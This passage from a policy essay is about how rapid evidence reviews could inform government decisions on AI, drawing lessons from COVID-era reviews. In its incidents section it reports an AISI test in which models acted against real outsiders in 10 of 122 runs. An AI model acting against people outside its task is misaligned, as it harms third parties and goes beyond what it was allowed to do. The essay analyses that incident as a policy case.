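- more accurate reviewers, with a false-alarm rate below about 23%;
- slower measurement, taking more than about five months to give an answer;
- permanent damage of more than about £4.75 million soon after the launch of a harmful system.

Permanent damage is the most worrying figure because it has no upper limit. If it came to £50 million, launching and measuring would cost £22.9 million on average, while waiting would still cost £4.8 million. Measurement is useful only if the department can act on what it learns, so it doesn't work for a model whose weights a company has already published. To allow measurement, the company could let people use the model on its own computers before publishing the weights.

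Waiting also relies on somebody else trying the system. If every department waited, there would be no evidence, and a year of waiting would cost £7.2 million on average.

### Starting from the decision

During the pandemic the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, tried to answer officials' questions quickly. Their usual studies took 18 to 24 months. According to Marcotte and Suhay's *An Initial Evaluation of the Societal Experts Action Network (SEAN)*, a standing committee of the Academies issued its first "rapid expert consultation" on 14 March 2020 and ten more by 8 April. These were short written answers to specific questions, such as how well fabric masks worked. The committee had produced 15 by January 2021, as listed in the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* (2022).

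The Societal Experts Action Network, set up in May 2020, did the same for the social sciences, mainly for state and local officials. *Informing Decisionmakers in Real Time*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by people who ran the network, explains that they put officials' questions ahead of those the researchers thought most important. A small team wrote each answer, peer reviewers usually had 48 hours to comment, and the whole process took four to eight weeks. Universities asked in the summer of 2020 how to test students for COVID. The network held four online meetings in October and published its advice in December, in time for the spring term.

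Marcotte and Suhay interviewed representatives of five organisations that used the network's work. The representatives found it authoritative and timely, but several thought the reports and online seminars were too detailed or academic for many of their members. In a survey of people who had attended the seminars, 43% said they or their organisation had changed something as a result. But only 5% of those invited replied, and just 3% of those who gave an occupation were public officials. The National Science Foundation, which funded the evaluation, had also helped pay for the network. The evaluation is decent evidence that experts can answer officials' questions within weeks, but it doesn't show whether the answers were right.

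For AI, it would be sensible to copy the first step, in which the decision-maker helps set the question. "Should we let staff use this model on confidential files this year?" is manageable in a review of a few weeks, while "Is this model dangerous?" is too vague. Garritty and colleagues also advise checking beforehand that the review's users understand the planned shortcuts and accept the possible biases.

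### Facts, judgements and recommendations

Fast advice should keep these three things apart, because they go wrong in different ways. The International AI Safety Report goes furthest in this by making no policy recommendations. That probably makes it easier for experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations to work on one text, but ministers have to get their policy advice elsewhere. A national review could include recommendations if it showed which facts and which value judgements each one depended on.

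Here is how a review could have presented METR's 2025 trial of programmers to a department setting its budget. The certainty ratings, advice and dates are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the department budget for savings from AI coding tools next year? |
| Fact | Sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (range 2% to 39%). |
| Conditions | They worked on their own open-source projects with the tools of February to June 2025. |
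| Judgement | AI probably did not speed up programmers like these. Certainty: low. |
| Evidence against | Most earlier studies, often with artificial tasks, found that AI saved time. |
| Recommendation | Don't budget for savings yet. Let staff try the tools. |
| What to measure | Time per finished task, allowing AI on some tasks at random. Start before staff get used to the tools. |
| Evidence ends | June 2025 |
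| Review | January 2026, or sooner if developers release much better tools or a larger trial reports. |

Such a table is easier to fill in with hindsight. Still, anyone who found it in the summer of 2026 would have seen that it was out of date, which they could not have told from the claim "AI makes programmers slower".

**Certainty.** GRADE, the four-level scale that Cochrane uses, works reasonably well for AI. Randomised trials start at high certainty. The trial of novices in a biology laboratory would lose a level because so few people succeeded, and another if the question is about today's models, which it did not test. Losing both levels would leave it at low certainty, which is a much better summary for a minister than "no significant difference". Garritty and colleagues allow one person to do the grading if a second checks it. Reviewers who can't apply GRADE should say so and still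 comment on how confident they are.

Garritty and colleagues judge whether a review is current by the date of its last search more than by its publication date. The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out in February and covered evidence published before December 2025. In the previous edition, Bengio added a page at the front about o3, advising readers to assume that AI had become more capable since the cutoff. He admitted that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought one of o3's results was out of reach. The page was quick to add, and it kept the rest of the report from misleading people on the day it appeared.

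**Measurement.** Reviewers should name the outcome that would show whether a decision was right, and the data to collect before anything changes. METR's second trial had trouble because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and the department in this example would have the same problem if it started measuring late. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Answers in the App Store?* (2023), the British government never commissioned an independent study of how well contact-tracing apps worked. The NHS app had cost £35 million of the £13.5 billion for NHS Test and Trace, but there was still little evidence of how it affected users' behaviour or how it compared with alternatives that didn't rely on phones. Pre-release tests can't fill that kind of gap for AI because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, they don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

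**Dissent.** The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists a section called "Differing views" on its contents page. Its summary states that some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. A minister can plan for both. Averaging the two views into "moderate progress" would have produced a forecast that neither group believed. The two full editions acknowledge that contributors disagree, but neither has a section of that name.

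### Incidents

When an AI system does something unexpected, people want to know at once what happened, why, and what to do about it. Reports should separate these answers because the first is usually much more reliable than the others. AISI's test of July 2026, in which models attacked real outsiders, could look like this in the first week:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observed | In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI found no resulting harm. |
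| Inferred about the cause | The task was hard, a faulty setup made it look impossible in some runs, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. Certainty: low. |
| Not known | How often models would do this in other conditions, and how far they believed the scenario was fictional. |
| Advised whatever the cause | Restrict internet access during such tests. |
| Advised only if the inference is right | Give clear instructions, and check in a simulation whether they work. |

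The advice in the table is illustrative and did not come from AISI. When the explanation changed in October, a reader of this table could have corrected the second row without doubting the first. Splitting the advice also lets a laboratory act the same day on the part that doesn't depend on the cause.

### Living reviews and why they lapsed

A date for reviewing advice is useful only if someone does the review. During COVID, many teams started living reviews, promising to update them as new evidence appeared. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, counted 97 living reviews on COVID by November 2022.

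In *Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews*, De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025) checked what became of the 25 reviews. By June 2023, the review teams had updated eight once and only four more than once, and had never updated the other 13. Six reviews were scheduled for updates every four to six months, and one kept to that schedule. The researchers also compared the studies included in 16 reviews of treatment or prevention with a full list of trials. The reviews covered 118 trials and lacked another 119, which had more than 36,000 participants.

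This was still better than the average for other publishers' living reviews, and the updates did matter. Teams updated 12 reviews and reported whether the conclusions had changed for eight of them. The conclusions had changed in six of those eight.

De Silva and colleagues interviewed six people who had worked on 14 of the reviews. Funding ran out, and clinicians went back to their normal jobs. Teams had to screen many poor studies, and one retired its review because new research was repetitive and wasn't making the review more informative. Cochrane's editing also slowed. It published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later that quickly. Two of the researchers hold editorial roles at Cochrane, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failings.

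Most review authors thought their conclusions still stood even though their searches were old. They may have been right, but readers couldn't tell, because the website had no simple way to show a review's status. In June 2023 the site still labelled 20 of the 25 reviews as living. Only one of these gave readers access to evidence found after publication, through a public spreadsheet. Cochrane proposed three status labels in 2016 ("Up to date", "Update pending" and "No update planned") but never introduced them.

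The International AI Safety Report has done better so far, with two updates in late 2025. In the foreword to the October update, Bengio wrote that the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication, with significant changes sometimes happening within weeks. But even a report every few months would miss a change like the one on AISI's harder network.

Updating single claims would be cheaper than updating whole reports. A team could keep a public list of the 20 or so claims that matter most to current decisions, each with its certainty, the date it was last checked and the event that would change it. For a claim that no model can complete a certain test, that event is a model completing it, and one person could check for this every week. Whoever commissions the review should fund the updates in the original contract, with an end date, and the team should mark the list as closed when the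 money stops. Most of Cochrane's "living" labels were less useful to readers than an honest "No update planned" would have been.

### Whether careful wording helps readers

Randomised trials have tested how members of the public react to statements about uncertainty in advice to wear glasses or other eye protection against COVID. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception* reports that people who read that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less than people who read that it was of high quality. They also thought eye protection was less effective and were less inclined to wear it. Labelling the evidence by its "certainty" instead of its "quality" made no difference to trust or intentions.

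*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* describes parallel trials in Norway and the United States in which stating the uncertainty also made people less likely to intend to wear glasses. In the Norwegian trial, giving a margin of error along with plain language lowered trust in the information, but in the American trial the drop was much smaller and not statistically significant.

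So readers notice these labels and adjust their intentions, as intended, since someone who is less sure that glasses work ought to be less keen to wear them. But when uncertain advice turns out to be right, officials who were honest about the uncertainty will have made people less keen to follow it. These readers were members of the public considering a minor precaution, and a minister's adviser deciding on AI rules might react differently. The result also doesn't cover the rest of the layout, such as review dates or recorded dissent, so the case for those features rests on what went wrong without them.

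Policymakers may also expect more than reviewers can deliver. According to *Performing rapid reviews*, they will generally give up some certainty for speed but still expect a rapid review to be nearly as valid as a systematic one. Unless reviewers describe their shortcuts and grade their findings, that expectation goes uncorrected.

### Objections

These weights come from a handful of reviews about one disease, which is a good reason not to express them as percentages. Some of them hardly depend on the sample, though, because a statement about existing studies is easy to check wherever it appears, and a number without its conditions is ambiguous in any field. The weight for predicted harms depends most on the COVID evidence, and experience with AI could easily change it.

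Others will object that ministers ignore hedged advice. Two of the representatives Marcotte and Suhay interviewed wanted fewer and more practical points, and the trials suggest that doubt weakens the urge to act. One answer is to put the recommendation first, in one firm sentence, and the certainty directly after it. An adviser could write, "Don't publish the weights this year; we have low certainty about the risk, but you couldn't reverse the decision." Advice can be firm even when the facts are uncertain. In the benefits example, measuring was the best option at both 25% and 40%.

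Review dates could also give people an excuse for delay. A company facing a new rule might argue that the government should wait for the next version of the evidence, and there will always be a next version. A government can prevent this by keeping its current decision in force until someone changes it, even if a review is late. A review date also doesn't guarantee a timely update. The WHO's 2020 brief on immunity had an expiry date, yet its replacement came months after the first strong evidence. Reviews therefore need a trigger as well as a date, such as the publication of the first large study.

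The most serious objection is that none of this suits irreversible harm. Asking for graded evidence on whether AI helps people to make biological weapons might mean waiting for an attack. In 2025 several developers instead released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. The laboratory trial later found no significant benefit from the AI models of mid-2025, but that doesn't show that the safeguards were a mistake, because a company can quickly loosen a safeguard but can't undo the release of a virus.

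In the benefits example, too, a large permanent loss outweighed everything else, including the reviewers' accuracy. But no test can rule out every harm, so a rule that always favours caution would block every new system. Reviewers who want an exception should explain how the harm would happen and why nobody could reverse it. They should examine the harms of delay in the same way, because launching the second NHS app later would have led to more COVID deaths, which are also irreversible.
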